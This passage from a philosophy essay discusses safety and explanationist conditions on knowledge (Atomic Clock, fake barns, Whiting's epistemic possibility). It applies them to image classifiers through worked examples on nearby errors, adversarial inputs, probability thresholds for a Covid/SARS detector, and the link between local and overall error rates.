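The objection gets more support from cases in which someone seems to know something but could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh's argument assumes that a belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge. If the people in these cases do have knowledge, that premise is false.

In the original version of Comesaña's party case, a guest nearly goes disguised as Michael, whom the host wants to avoid. If he had, Judy would have given him the usual directions and the host would have moved the party. He drops the idea at the last moment, and he seems to learn from her directions where the party is. In a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery and would have poisoned the water with a tasteless toxin if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, because, as Neta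 and Rohrbaugh put it, the threats "remain purely counterfactual".

Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, agrees that the guest and the drinker have knowledge but holds that their beliefs are safe, because the danger had passed before they formed them. He compares them with someone who finds a gas mask just as poison gas comes under the door. She nearly died, but she is safe once she puts the mask on. Likewise, nobody threatens the water after the lottery draw. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) also denies that the party case refutes the more complicated condition Sosa proposed in 2002, though it finds that condition insufficient for knowledge.

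A successful counterexample must therefore involve a danger that is still present when the person forms the belief. Bogardus offers one called Atomic Clock. Smith works at a cereal factory, and she knows that the clock on her office wall is the most accurate in the world. It keeps time with a sensor that detects changes of energy level in caesium atoms, and the decay of a nearby radioactive isotope could disrupt the sensor. Such isotopes are hardly ever found in a cereal factory, but this morning someone has left a small amount of one near the clock. It could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22.

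Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. Today she walks in at 8:22. The isotope hasn't decayed, so the clock is working. She reads it and correctly believes that it is 8:22.

Bogardus thinks the woman reading the clock obviously knows the time, because the clock is excellent and was working properly, and it is no accident that its reading was correct. But her belief is unsafe. In many nearby worlds the isotope has already decayed and stopped the clock, and she arrives a little earlier or later, sees 8:22 and forms a false belief. Bogardus chose radioactive decay because it is a matter of chance, so the clock could have stopped even if everything before had been the same.

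Some defenders of safety reply that Smith's belief is safe but not *safely* safe, meaning that it could easily have been unsafe. Similarly, someone who crosses a bridge while Godzilla is rampaging nearby might say afterwards that she crossed safely. Bogardus answers that Smith's belief isn't safe by Sosa's, Pritchard's or John Hawthorne's definitions, and that in ordinary English too, a clock that could stop at any moment isn't a safe way to tell the time.

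He leaves Williamson out, because Williamson lets judgements about knowledge help settle which cases are similar. If Smith knows, Williamson can say that the worlds with a frozen clock aren't similar enough to count.

### A camera that could have failed

The same thing can happen to a classifier. Suppose a camera photographs whatever bird lands on a post, and an accurate classifier labels the picture, responding only to the bird. A radioactive speck near the camera's memory chip could decay at any moment. If it did, the camera would send the same stored photograph of a gull every time. This morning the speck hasn't decayed, so when a gull lands, the camera photographs it and the classifier returns "gull".

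Suppose the chip has failed in half of the nearby worlds, and that gulls and warblers land equally often whether or not it has. Then 100 nearby worlds divide up as follows:

| | Gull on the post | Warbler on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Camera working | 25, labelled "gull" | 25, labelled "warbler" |
| Chip failed | 25, labelled "gull" | 25, labelled "gull" |

The classifier returns "gull" in 75 of these worlds, but there is a gull on the post in only 50 of those, or two thirds, so the actual output is unsafe. Yet that label came from a sharp photograph of a gull, through a working camera and an accurate classifier. An engineer who knew about the speck would replace the camera before relying on any more labels, but the need to replace it wouldn't make this label defective.

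The camera gives false labels only in worlds where something that in fact works has broken, whereas the background classifier would mislabel a warbler on water while working exactly as it does now. Atomic Clock and the camera case suggest that errors don't count against a true output if they would require a breakdown. They don't show the same about errors that would require no change in the classifier. Russell's stopped clock suggests that such errors do count, since someone who looked at it five minutes later would get the wrong time from the same clock in the same condition.

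### Counting methods

Fernando Broncano-Berrocal used a similar distinction to defend safety against Atomic Clock. Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, set out his defence and reject it. He accepts that Smith knows, but argues that her belief is safe after all. Safety compares uses of the same method, and he thinks that reading a working clock and reading a stopped one are different methods. On his rule, two uses belong to one method only if all of the following hold:

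- They are equally reliable about the same propositions over the same circumstances.
- They use the same kind of source, such as vision or testimony.
- The person's circumstances in the second use are among those in which the method of the first is reliable.

Bogardus and Marxen object that nobody could use a thoroughly bad method twice under this rule. If someone predicts elections by watching cheese curdle, there are no circumstances in which the method is reliable, so each attempt would have to be a new method. A lucky true prediction would then be safe, because its method would have no other uses to compare it with. The rule also treats some different methods as the same, such as guessing by tossing a coin and guessing by rolling a die. And it prevents a method from failing because of bad conditions, since using a pocket calculator at the bottom of the sea, where it goes wrong, would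 be a different method from using it on a desk.

Their remaining objection is that if a stopped clock makes for a different method, looking at a fake barn should be a different method from looking at a real one. Someone who had mistaken 40 fakes for barns would then know that he was looking at a barn when he finally came to a real one, which seems wrong. Bogardus and Marxen admit that the opposing view has some intuitive appeal, because a taxi with a sober driver and the same taxi with a drunk driver do seem, in a way, to be two different ways of getting home, but they think the objections outweigh that appeal.

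Part of the problem is easier for a trained classifier because it computes a fixed function, so there is a definite answer to whether two runs use the same one. The background classifier uses the same function for a gull on water as for a warbler on water, so its defenders can't plausibly blame the error on a different method. The camera case remains difficult. If the method is the classifier alone, the failed chip doesn't change it, but if the method includes the camera, we have to decide whether the failed chip makes it a different method, which is the same dispute as in the taxi case.

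Vandenburgh's causal safety also gives no clear answer about whether Smith knows the time. A frozen clock is an error in the link between the time and the reading, and Vandenburgh ignores errors that are absent and improbable. Good clocks rarely stop, but this one, next to the isotope, is very likely to. Vandenburgh could therefore count Smith as knowing only by using the probability for good clocks in general.

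### Errors very close by

In *Close Error, Visual Perception, and Neural Phase*, Bricker challenges a more basic assumption that defenders of safety make, that known beliefs differ from other true beliefs in their modal profile. A belief's modal profile is the pattern of truth and error in the worlds around it. Bricker thinks the assumption seems plausible because philosophers imagine that good eyesight, in good conditions, can't easily go wrong, which he doubts.

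His evidence comes from neuroscience. Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in several rhythms, one of which repeats about ten times a second. Several experiments have found that people's ability to detect a faint flash of light depends on when in this cycle it appears, though a later study partly contradicts them. Since the cycle takes only about a tenth of a second, a person could very easily have been at another point in it when the flash appeared.

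Bricker imagines Charles, who can reliably tell whether a light has flashed, except during a small part of his cycle, less than 1% of it. Suppose Charles is outside that part, no light flashes, and he believes there was no flash. He surely knows this. Yet in some extremely close worlds, a light flashes while he is inside that part, and he still believes there was no flash. If Charles knows, Pritchard's lenient version of safety fails as a requirement for knowledge, as does the strict one, because even the lenient version forbids errors in the closest worlds.

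The experiments support only part of this. Bricker admits that the real effect is small and matters only for faint, very short flashes of the kind used in laboratories. In one study, people detected only 54% of the flashes, so it isn't clear that they knew anything by looking. Bricker invented the rest of Charles's case, and it depends on the judgement that Charles knows. He also considers the reply that Charles uses a different method during the bad part of the cycle. But the detection rate changes throughout the cycle, so by the same reasoning nearly every point would have its own method, and two people would rarely use the same one.

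Bricker leaves room for a very weak condition that allows errors even in the closest worlds, as long as they are few. Charles meets this condition, though Bricker suspects he would lose his knowledge if the bad part took up a third of the cycle. Bricker thinks the weak condition gives up much of what made safety attractive. The loss seems smaller for classifiers, since developers can estimate the share of errors over nearby cases. But the condition is then close to Buijsman's local reliability, and whether the background classifier meets it depends on the same choice of weights.

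### Tendencies and future use

None of this shows that errors that never happen are always irrelevant. A wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and its fragility is an actual property that comes from how the glass is made. Similarly, the background classifier actually has a tendency to label warblers on water "gull", even if it never receives an image of one. Anyone who defines reliability as a propensity already judges classifiers by such tendencies.

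This explains how an event that never happens can be relevant, but not every tendency is a fault. The glass also tends to melt in a furnace, and buyers don't consider that a defect. In Bogardus's comparison, a sturdy bridge stays sturdy when Godzilla is nearby, even though crossing it becomes dangerous, because sturdiness depends on how the bridge is built. The speck near the camera chip is an external threat, like Godzilla. The background classifier's tendency is more like a weakness in the bridge's structure, because it comes from what the training produced.

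Another reply is that people usually evaluate a classifier to decide whether to rely on its next output, and 950 true outputs don't by themselves imply anything about the next one. Anyone who infers from them that the classifier will be right about 95% of the time is already making a claim about photographs it hasn't labelled.

This is correct, but a defender of safety needs to show more. The next photographs aren't part of the track record, but somebody will take them, and the classifier will then be right or wrong about them. It will never classify a photograph that nobody takes. In practice, people seldom know which photographs will turn up, so a careful tester considers many that never do. People can tell the two kinds of photograph apart only when they know enough about the future, as the owner of a retired classifier does.

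### Testing the actual function

The objection is also weaker for classifiers than for people, because a tester can check what a classifier would have done by pasting a warbler into a photo of the same stretch of water and running the program. To work out what a birdwatcher would have believed if a warbler had landed there, we have to imagine another version of that morning, including where she was looking and how tired she was.

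Let f be the trained function, x the actual photograph of the gull, and x′ the altered one. Consider the claim that if the input had been x′, the output would have been "gull". If f would have been the same, this claim is true exactly when f(x′) = "gull". The same f labelled x, and its value for x′ is as much a fact about it as its value for x. Only x′ is non-actual, in the sense that no camera took that photograph.

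Anyone who counts only what the classifier did must also count its errors on altered photographs once a tester runs them. Suppose she swaps the bird in each of the 950 photographs that the background classifier labelled correctly. It gets every swapped photograph wrong, so its record falls to 950 true outputs out of 1,950, or about 49%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. To keep the figure at 95%, the objector has to leave out the tests, presumably because they aren't the kind of input that matters. That is a reasonable position, but it differs from the objection that the errors never happened.

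The argument assumes that f would have been the same, which may be false if warblers had always been common on water. The developers might then have collected photographs of them there, and training would have produced a different function. Some systems also keep learning while in use, so a test today might not show what the system would have done last week. The test covers only the function, not the camera or the person who reads the label. The tester also has to know the correct label for the altered photograph, which is easy if she pasted the warbler in herself but may be impossible if she blurred the bird heavily.

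Above all, the argument doesn't show why x′ should matter. A classifier whose only labels are "gull" and "warbler" is also wrong about a photograph of a lawnmower and about random static. Those errors are also facts about the actual function, but they are no reason to doubt its label for a clear photograph of a gull. The warbler on water may matter because it could easily have been there, or because the photograph would have looked so similar. It may also matter because the user is asking which of the two birds is present, and x′ is a case in which only the answer differs. These reasons can support different tests, and we can't choose between them from the fact that f(x′) is false alone.

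### Outputs given because they are true

Bogardus and Perrin (2020) offer an account of knowledge, called explanationism, that doesn't depend on errors in other worlds. The title of their article, *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, is also their definition of knowledge. They contrast explanationism with modalism, the view that knowledge requires a method that wouldn't easily go wrong or wouldn't have produced the belief if it were false.

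Explanationism fits the clock cases well. Smith believes that it is 8:22 because it is 8:22, since the working clock responds to the time. The person who looks at the stopped clock believes that it is noon because the clock broke at twelve, and the actual time has nothing to do with its reading. The view partly satisfies the objector, because it concerns why someone actually formed a belief. It also implies, as defenders of safety hold, that a true output can be defective.

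The two accounts give different verdicts once it is clear what produced an output. Another hypothetical classifier looks for a gull's bill. If it finds one, it returns "gull", and otherwise it goes by the background. It labels a gull on water correctly because of the bill. If a warbler replaced the gull, the classifier would find no gull's bill, go by the water, and still return "gull".

| Output or belief | Could it easily have been false? | Is it held or given because it is true? |
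|---|---|---|
| Smith's belief about the time | Yes | Yes |
| The belief based on the stopped clock | Yes | No |
| "Gull" from the threatened camera | Yes | Yes |
| "Gull" on water from the background classifier | Yes, if the swap is nearby | No |
| "Gull" on water from the bill-first classifier | Yes, if the swap is nearby | Yes |
| The belief in a hidden sheep that could hardly be elsewhere | No | No |

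None of the background classifier's 950 true outputs meets the explanationist condition if the bird and the background don't influence each other, as in Makar and colleagues' composite images. This result requires no claim about how easily a warbler could have been there.

The case of wild birds is less clear. If water attracts gulls, the water explains both the gull's presence and the label, but the gull still doesn't explain the label. An explanationist could therefore say that the label's truth doesn't explain why the classifier gives it. But people seem to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, and tomorrow's sunrise can't explain today's belief. At most, the two have a common explanation in how the solar system works. If that is enough for knowledge, it isn't obvious why the water isn't enough too. Bogardus and Perrin (2023) describe the requirement as "the right sort of explanatory relation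 to the truth", so the answer depends on which relations are of the right sort. Networks trained on Waterbirds also raise a question of degree, because they respond partly to the bird and partly to the background.

Fake barns are also a problem for explanationism. Jones believes he is looking at a barn because it is a barn, so the view seems to imply that he knows it is one, although most people say he doesn't. Gualtiero Piccinini, Dario Mortini, and Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon have between them proposed five counterexamples in which a belief meets the explanationist condition without being knowledge. Mortini also argues that the view conflicts with a plausible closure principle (roughly, that people know what they competently deduce from what they know). Bogardus and Perrin (2023) reply to all of these objections and think none succeeds.

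Explanationists still need altered photographs to find out why a classifier gave its label. The background classifier and the bill-first classifier both return "gull" for a warbler on water, so swapping the bird doesn't distinguish them. The tester should also keep the gull and change the water to land, which makes the background classifier switch to "warbler" while the bill-first classifier still returns "gull". For an explanationist, that false "warbler" is evidence about what produced the original label, and it would be equally good evidence if no gull ever went near land. However, many philosophers think that claims about what explains what are themselves claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If they are right, explanationism too depends on cases that never occur, though they needn't be cases that could easily have occurred.

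## Which possible worlds count as near

Whether a possible warbler on the water makes the label "gull" unsafe depends on whether a world with a warbler there is near. Philosophers who accept the safety condition often mean different things by "near". 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, a summary of the philosopher's analysis, mentions accounts that define nearness by danger, chance, similarity or normality, and makes the point that their supporters agree much less than they seem to. Machine learning appears to offer a more definite notion of nearness, because a classifier's inputs are lists of numbers and there are standard ways to measure the distance between two such lists.

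### Distance between inputs

One simple measure of the distance between two images is the average difference between corresponding pixels. We could call two worlds near when this distance between their images is below some limit ε. Vandenburgh argues that this would count some distant worlds as near and some near worlds as distant.

If a patient with Covid had stood a few centimetres to one side during a chest x-ray, hardly anything else would have been different, but the distance between that image and the actual one could be large because the pixels would no longer line up. (In a row of ten pixels that alternate between black and white, shifting the pattern by one pixel changes all ten.) Now suppose the patient doesn't have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and made the patient's x-ray look exactly like the original. The distance between the images is zero, but the worlds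 are far apart because the patient is healthy in one of them and someone has broken into the hospital's records.

Any definition of safety that relies on input distance alone fails because of cases like the hacked record. A forged copy of any image is possible. If two worlds were near whenever their images were identical, every output would be false in some nearby world, so no output would be safe.

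Engineers can still learn something about the function from input distance. Freiesleben (2023), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, describes how they explain a single output by looking for the closest alternative input that would have produced the output the person wanted. For example, they might find that a program would have predicted no stroke for a patient if her body mass index had been 27 instead of 33. This is a fact about the program, and the distance between 33 and 27 doesn't settle whether her real risk of a stroke, which depends on her body, would also have fallen. Freiesleben uses the same distinction to define adversarial examples as changes to the input that alter the prediction but not the thing predicted. To judge safety, we need to know both what the classifier would have returned and what would have been true.

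### Similarity between whole situations

An obvious alternative is to compare whole situations. But similar in what respects? Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, relies on rules from David Lewis, given here in order of importance:

1. Avoid widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep large regions of the world the same.
3. Avoid small, local violations of the laws.

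Lewis designed these rules for claims such as "if the president had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". A world after a nuclear war looks very different from ours, but by these rules it can still be one of the nearest worlds in which the president presses the button. Similarity in this sense doesn't depend on how alike two worlds look at the end.

In the x-ray example, the rules sensibly count a world where the patient stands elsewhere as nearer than one where the record is hacked. The patient could stand elsewhere without any change to the laws of nature or to most of the world, while the hacked record would require a good deal of history to be different.

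Hawthorne questions the use of similarity to decide which worlds count as near. In a case from Sosa, someone sends a bag down the chute of a tall building and expects it to reach the basement shortly. Pritchard holds that any world where it doesn't get there must differ a good deal from ours. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne replies that in physics tiny changes among particles can have strange large-scale results, so the bag may get stuck in some worlds extremely similar to ours. If those worlds count as near, hardly any belief about the future is safe. The same problem arises for classifiers, since a minute disturbance in a memory chip could change an output.

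### A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

A case of Vandenburgh's also raises a problem for judging nearness by similarity. A detector is good at telling Covid patients from healthy ones, but it also labels patients with SARS, a related disease, "Covid". He gives no figures, so suppose it flags 95% of Covid patients, 90% of SARS patients and 1% of healthy ones. Two hospitals each use it on 10,000 people, and one of the hospitals has an outbreak of SARS.

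| | Ordinary hospital | Outbreak hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Covid patients flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| SARS patients flagged | 9 of 10 | 450 of 500 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 8,990 | 85 of 8,500 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| "Covid" labels that are false | 99 of 1,049 (9%) | 535 of 1,485 (36%) |

Accuracy falls by only about four points, but false "Covid" labels become four times as common. Vandenburgh holds that during an outbreak all the detector's Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones, because a correctly diagnosed patient could easily have been a SARS patient. He thinks the diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare.

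This difference is hard to explain by similarity between worlds. In either hospital, a SARS patient could have been next in the queue, and it would take much the same change to bring that about. So if such a world is near for the outbreak hospital, it should also be near for the ordinary one.

Vandenburgh instead suggests that a possibility is near when its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. He treats the patient as a random draw from the people the hospital sees. Given the label "Covid", the probability of SARS is 0.9% in the ordinary hospital (9 in 1,049) and 30% in the outbreak hospital (450 in 1,485). The detector computes the same function in both hospitals, so on this measure an output's safety depends on where people use the classifier as well as on how it works.

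### Choosing a threshold

How common does SARS have to be before a SARS patient is a nearby possibility? Keep the number of Covid patients at 1,000 and replace healthy people with SARS patients one at a time. The answer depends entirely on the threshold:

| Threshold | SARS patients needed among 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12 |
| 5% | 61 |
| 10% | 129 |
| 20% | 289 |
| 30% | 493 |

Nothing special happens at any of these points. With a threshold of 10%, for example, 950 correct diagnoses become unsafe when the 129th SARS patient arrives, although the detector and the other patients have not changed.

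Vandenburgh's own judgements narrow the choice of threshold a little. For diagnoses in the ordinary hospital to be safe, the threshold must be above 8.6%, the probability that a flagged person there is healthy. For diagnoses in the outbreak hospital to be unsafe, it must be below about 30%. But he also thinks an eyewitness who is right about 80% of the time can give people knowledge. If the same threshold applies to that case, it can't be much below 20%, so a hospital where nearly one "Covid" label in five belonged to a SARS patient could still be giving safe diagnoses. He could avoid this result by letting the threshold vary, an option he leaves open, but he would then need a rule for varying it.

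A worse difficulty is that the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the 450 flagged SARS patients in the outbreak hospital fall equally into ten age groups, so that each group accounts for only 3% of the "Covid" labels. With a threshold of 10%, "a patient with SARS" is a nearby possibility, but "a patient with SARS in her forties" isn't, and neither is a SARS patient in any of the other nine age groups. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) discusses the general problem of many small risks adding up to a large one, and points out that it threatens the idea that people can extend their knowledge by competent deduction.

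The natural repair is to add up all the ways the label could be false and compare the total with the threshold. This works, but the total is the share of "Covid" labels that are false in that hospital. Safety then amounts to high precision where the classifier is used, which a reliabilist could require without mentioning possible worlds.

Whiting thinks that context plausibly determines how near is near enough. Williamson would let judgements about knowledge help set the threshold, but then a hospital couldn't use it to find out whether its doctors know their patients' diagnoses. Comparing harms gives a more definite answer. If sending a SARS patient to the Covid ward does 20 times as much harm as waiting for a second test, the second test is worth the wait once more than 5% of flagged patients have SARS. This is a principled threshold for ordering tests, but it seems odd to say that a slower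 test makes the SARS patient a more remote possibility.

### Choosing a place

Probabilities also depend on which population we count. In the fake barn case, Vandenburgh prefers the frequencies someone would find by sampling her local surroundings, where most apparent barns are fakes. He admits that this choice is disputable, and cites experiments in which many people said that the person looking at the real barn does know that it is a barn.

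"Local" can still mean several things. Suppose the outbreak hospital sends all 500 SARS patients and 100 of the Covid patients to a separate clinic. In the clinic, 450 of the 545 "Covid" labels (83%) belong to SARS patients. In the main building, 85 of the 940 "Covid" labels (9%) are false, and none belong to SARS patients. If the threshold for the total share of false labels is 10%, a correct diagnosis in the main building is safe when we count only that building and unsafe when we count the whole hospital. A doctor who knows which building she is in has good reason to use the figures for that building, but the definition of safety doesn't require it.

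Hawthorne thinks that using physical chance to avoid choosing a population would make knowledge of the past too easy and knowledge of the future too hard. On many views of physical chance, whatever has already happened has a chance of one. By the time the detector runs, it is already settled whether the patient has Covid, so every true diagnosis would be safe. A prediction about next week would have some tiny chance of being false, and if every such chance counted, no prediction would be safe.

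A probability threshold also needs a separate rule that the actual case always counts as near. In the ordinary hospital, nine SARS patients get the label "Covid". If the threshold is 10% for each kind of patient, neither SARS patients nor healthy people count as near, so these nine false labels would count as safe. Hawthorne notes that every case is at least close to itself, but a threshold alone doesn't guarantee this. Vandenburgh's causal version of safety does include such a rule, because it always counts errors that actually occur.

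In another respect probability does better than distance. Distance is symmetric, so if A is far from B, B is far from A. 3:16 AM describes Hawthorne's worry that this makes some terrible methods safe. Take a program that labels every x-ray of clear lungs "Covid", and suppose a hacker has replaced a Covid patient's x-ray with one of clear lungs. The program's output is true. If hacked worlds are far from ordinary ones, ordinary ones are far from this one, so there may be no nearby world where the output is false. Probability avoids this result, because healthy people with clear lungs are common in the hospital whether or not this particular record is genuine. (Hawthorne himself considers ranking worlds by how normal they are, which is also asymmetric.)

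### Images that someone has altered

The three measures can be compared on the cases so far, together with an adversarial example.

| Alternative to the actual case | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of situations | Probability in the place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient stands slightly to one side | Possibly far | Near | Near |
| A healthy patient with a forged x-ray | Identical | Far | Far, unless forgery is common |
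| A SARS patient in the ordinary hospital | Near, if the x-rays look alike | Arguably near | Far, if the threshold is above 0.9% |
| A SARS patient in the outbreak hospital | Near, if the x-rays look alike | Arguably near | Near, if the threshold is below 30% |
| An imperceptibly altered image, with no attackers about | Near | Far | Far |

Vandenburgh counts worlds with adversarial examples as distant unless attackers are likely. People can't always recognise a skilful lie, and a determined trickster could disguise a mule as a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at a zebra. Likewise, Vandenburgh thinks the possibility of a successful attack matters only if people use the classifier where an attack is likely enough. So a hospital could guard against attacks by making its detector harder to fool or by keeping strangers away from the x-rays.

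He makes an exception for places that nobody can secure. Anyone can post a picture on social media, and people who want to evade face recognition have a reason to keep improving their methods. He adds that if fake photographs become common enough on a site, nobody can know just by looking that a photograph there is genuine, even when it is. The fakes play the same role as the SARS patients in the outbreak hospital.

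Buijsman counts adversarial examples as similar inputs because the altered image is very close to the original, whether or not anyone would make the alteration. He accepts a few such failures, but would call a classifier unreliable if it went wrong in too many plausible cases.

The two views could be closer if an alteration that only an attacker would make doesn't count as "plausible" where there are no attackers. Otherwise they disagree about a well-guarded detector that would misread a large share of slightly altered x-rays. Vandenburgh can say that its outputs are safe because nobody can tamper with the images, while Buijsman would say that its users lack justification. Vandenburgh's answer seems better for a doctor who is considering a particular diagnosis and knows the images are protected. The failures on altered images matter more to someone choosing between detectors without knowing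 where hospitals will install them.

Guarding the inputs doesn't make every strange error remote, however. Researchers made a network misread a stop sign by putting strips of tape on it, but stickers and graffiti could have a similar effect without anyone meaning to fool a car. How near the worlds with such errors are depends on how often people put stickers or graffiti on signs.

### The same output or the same method

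So far, an error has counted against an output only if the classifier gives the same output in the nearby world. By this standard, the adversarial example of the panda doesn't make the original label "panda" unsafe, because the alteration changed the label to "gibbon". It could make the label "gibbon" unsafe on a photograph of a real gibbon, because an altered photograph of a panda could have received that label too.

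Hawthorne uses an example to explain why the method must be the same too. Someone sees that a woman is sitting down. In a nearby world the woman is standing, but the observer believes a liar who says she is sitting. That false belief has the same content as the true one, but it hardly seems to prevent the observer from knowing what they actually see. Similarly, a doctor who gets the label "Covid" from an excellent detector might have heard the same diagnosis from a careless colleague instead, and we can ignore that possibility.

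Some philosophers keep the method but drop the requirement of the same output. Collin (2018), in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*, sets out a version on which a belief is safe if, in all nearby worlds where the person forms a belief on the same basis, she forms a true one. If nearness depends on probability, the choice makes a large difference in the two hospitals:

| | Ordinary hospital | Outbreak hospital |
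|---|---|---|
| False "Covid" labels | 99 of 1,049 (9%) | 535 of 1,485 (36%) |
| False "no Covid" labels | 50 of 8,951 (0.6%) | 50 of 8,515 (0.6%) |
| False labels of either kind | 149 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 585 of 10,000 (6%) |

Suppose a correct label is safe when at most 5% of the relevant labels are false. If both kinds of label count as relevant, a correct "Covid" label in the ordinary hospital is safe, even though 9% of the "Covid" labels there are false. A correct "no Covid" label in the outbreak hospital is unsafe, even though only 0.6% of the "no Covid" labels there are false. Neither result helps a doctor decide whether to believe the label she has. Counting both kinds of label makes more sense for someone assessing the detector before it has labelled anybody.

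### Claims that could not have been false

Requiring the same output also has a weakness. Consider a program that labels every odd number "prime". Of the 50 odd numbers below 100, only 24 are prime. When the program labels 47 "prime", its output is true in every possible world, because 47 could not have failed to be prime. The output is therefore safe, even though the program's method is unreliable. The problem also arises outside arithmetic, since the particular gull in a photograph could not have been a warbler.

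One remedy is to count closely related claims as well. Hawthorne calls these epistemic counterparts, meaning beliefs formed in a similar way in similar circumstances. The program also labels 49 "prime", which is false, so on this view its output about 47 is unsafe. Vandenburgh reaches a similar result by treating the number as a variable that could have had another value, though he grants that applying causal models to arithmetic is contentious.

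Collin thinks this kind of remedy fails when a method produces only necessary truths. He imagines Gullible Joe, who believes every answer a fortune-telling toy gives him. The toy gives only identities that could not have been false, such as "water is H2O", and Joe has no idea where the toy came from. It gives no false answers in any nearby world, about the same subject or a related one, yet Joe's beliefs don't count as knowledge. Collin proposes considering ways the world *might be*, from the person's perspective, instead of ways it *might have been*.

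In Whiting's version of this idea, a world is epistemically possible for someone if she can't rule it out a priori, or roughly, by reasoning alone. Water is necessarily H2O, but a person who knows only that it is a clear, odourless liquid can't work that out by reasoning, so in some worlds that are epistemically possible for her, it is something else. Whiting also measures nearness from the person's total evidence instead of from the actual world. A belief is then safe if it is true in all the nearby epistemically possible worlds where the evidence for it is true.

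This helps more with Joe than with the program. Someone who can check by reasoning that 47 is prime can rule out every world where it isn't. It is then safe for her to believe that 47 is prime, even if she trusts the program without checking. Whiting accepts such results because his definition concerns what a person would be justified in believing, not whether she believes it for a good reason. Anyone who wants to criticise the program still has to consider what it returns for 49.

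Measuring from the evidence also changes the verdicts in the outbreak hospital. Suppose one doctor hasn't heard about the outbreak, and everything she knows suggests that SARS is extremely rare. Relative to her evidence, a SARS patient is a remote possibility, so she can safely believe the label "Covid", even about one of the 450 SARS patients who receive it. Whiting allows safe beliefs to be false, and he explores the idea that justification consists in safety of this kind. A colleague who has read the outbreak notice can't safely believe the same label about the same patient. This seems a fair way to judge the two doctors, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether to keep the detector.

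Nearness to someone's evidence also doesn't simply follow probability. Whiting imagines Miyuki, who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets and correctly believes that it lost. She doesn't know that powerful people had made sure she could never win. Her belief is safe on the usual definition, since she loses in every nearby world, but not on Whiting's, because a world where her ticket won fits what she knows about the lottery well enough to count as near. Whiting's result matches the common view that she doesn't know she lost, even though the odds against her ticket were 999 to 1.

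A doctor who knows only that one in 1,000 of a detector's "Covid" labels is false might seem to be in Miyuki's position, since for all she knows this label is the false one. Whiting denies that all everyday beliefs are like lottery beliefs. He thinks he won't have a heart attack tonight because he is healthy, exercises and has low blood pressure, not just because heart attacks are rare. The doctor also has evidence about the particular case, because the label comes from this patient's x-ray. How much that helps her depends on what she knows about how the detector classifies x-rays.

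## How error in nearby cases relates to the actual error rate

Once someone has decided which cases are near, they can count how many the classifier would get wrong. This count is related to the actual error rate because the classifier may later encounter those nearby cases in use. How closely the two are related depends on how often that happens.

### Three ways to measure error

Let e be the error rate of a classifier f over the deployment distribution. A case is an input together with its correct label.

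The local error r(x) is the probability that the classifier gives a false output for a randomly drawn case near the input x. Suppose a patient could have stood in any of 100 equally likely positions for a chest x-ray, and the detector would have given the wrong diagnosis for three of them. Then r(x) is 3%, whether or not the actual diagnosis is correct. To define r, we need a set of nearby cases and a probability for each.

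The robust error is the share of inputs with at least one error nearby. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the usual formula:

robust error = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(X + Δ) ≠ Y} ]

Here Δ is an alteration to the input, ε is the largest alteration allowed, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 if any allowed alteration produces a label other than Y. Since Δ can be zero, every actual error counts, so the robust error is at least e. It can be much higher. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of photographs has a robust error of 100% if every photograph has some allowed alteration that would make the classifier err.

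The robust error is the error rate the classifier would have if an attacker altered every input in the most damaging way. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore recommends worst-case measures for security and probabilistic measures for ordinary settings where keeping the risk of an error below an acceptable level is enough.

### The averaging result

The link between r and e follows from drawing two cases in a row:

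1. Draw a case at random from the deployment distribution.
2. Draw a nearby case around it, using the probabilities that define r.
3. For each starting input x, the chance of an error on the new case is r(x). Over all starting inputs, the chance is therefore the average of r(x).
4. Suppose that drawing nearby cases leaves the deployment distribution unchanged, so that the new cases contain the same mix as the original ones. Then the chance of an error on a new case is also e.

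So the average of r(x) equals e.

We can meet the condition in step 4 by sorting cases into groups and redrawing each case from its own group, at the frequencies found in use. Suppose a detector misreads 2 of 800 frontal x-rays and 8 of 200 side views. The local error is 0.25% for every frontal x-ray and 4% for every side view. The average is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 4% = 1%, which equals the actual error rate of 10 in 1,000. If we also form the groups so that all the cases in a group get the same output, the result applies directly to safety, which considers only nearby cases with the same output.

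The average also limits how many inputs can have a high local error. If a share p of inputs have a local error of t or more, they contribute at least p × t to the average. So p × t can't exceed e, and p is at most e/t. (This is a case of Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages.)

| Local error of at least | Largest possible share of inputs if e = 1% | Largest possible share of inputs if e = 5% |
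|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% |

No tighter limit is possible in general. If e = 1%, a tenth of the inputs could each have a local error of exactly 10% and the rest could have none.

This matters for anyone who thinks a reliable classifier must have mostly safe outputs. Suppose an output is safe if it is true and fewer than 10% of the nearby outputs are false. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of outputs fail the condition on nearby outputs, and at most another 1% are false themselves, so at least 89% are safe. On this version of safety, a low enough error rate in use guarantees that most outputs are safe, so there is no need to test for that separately.

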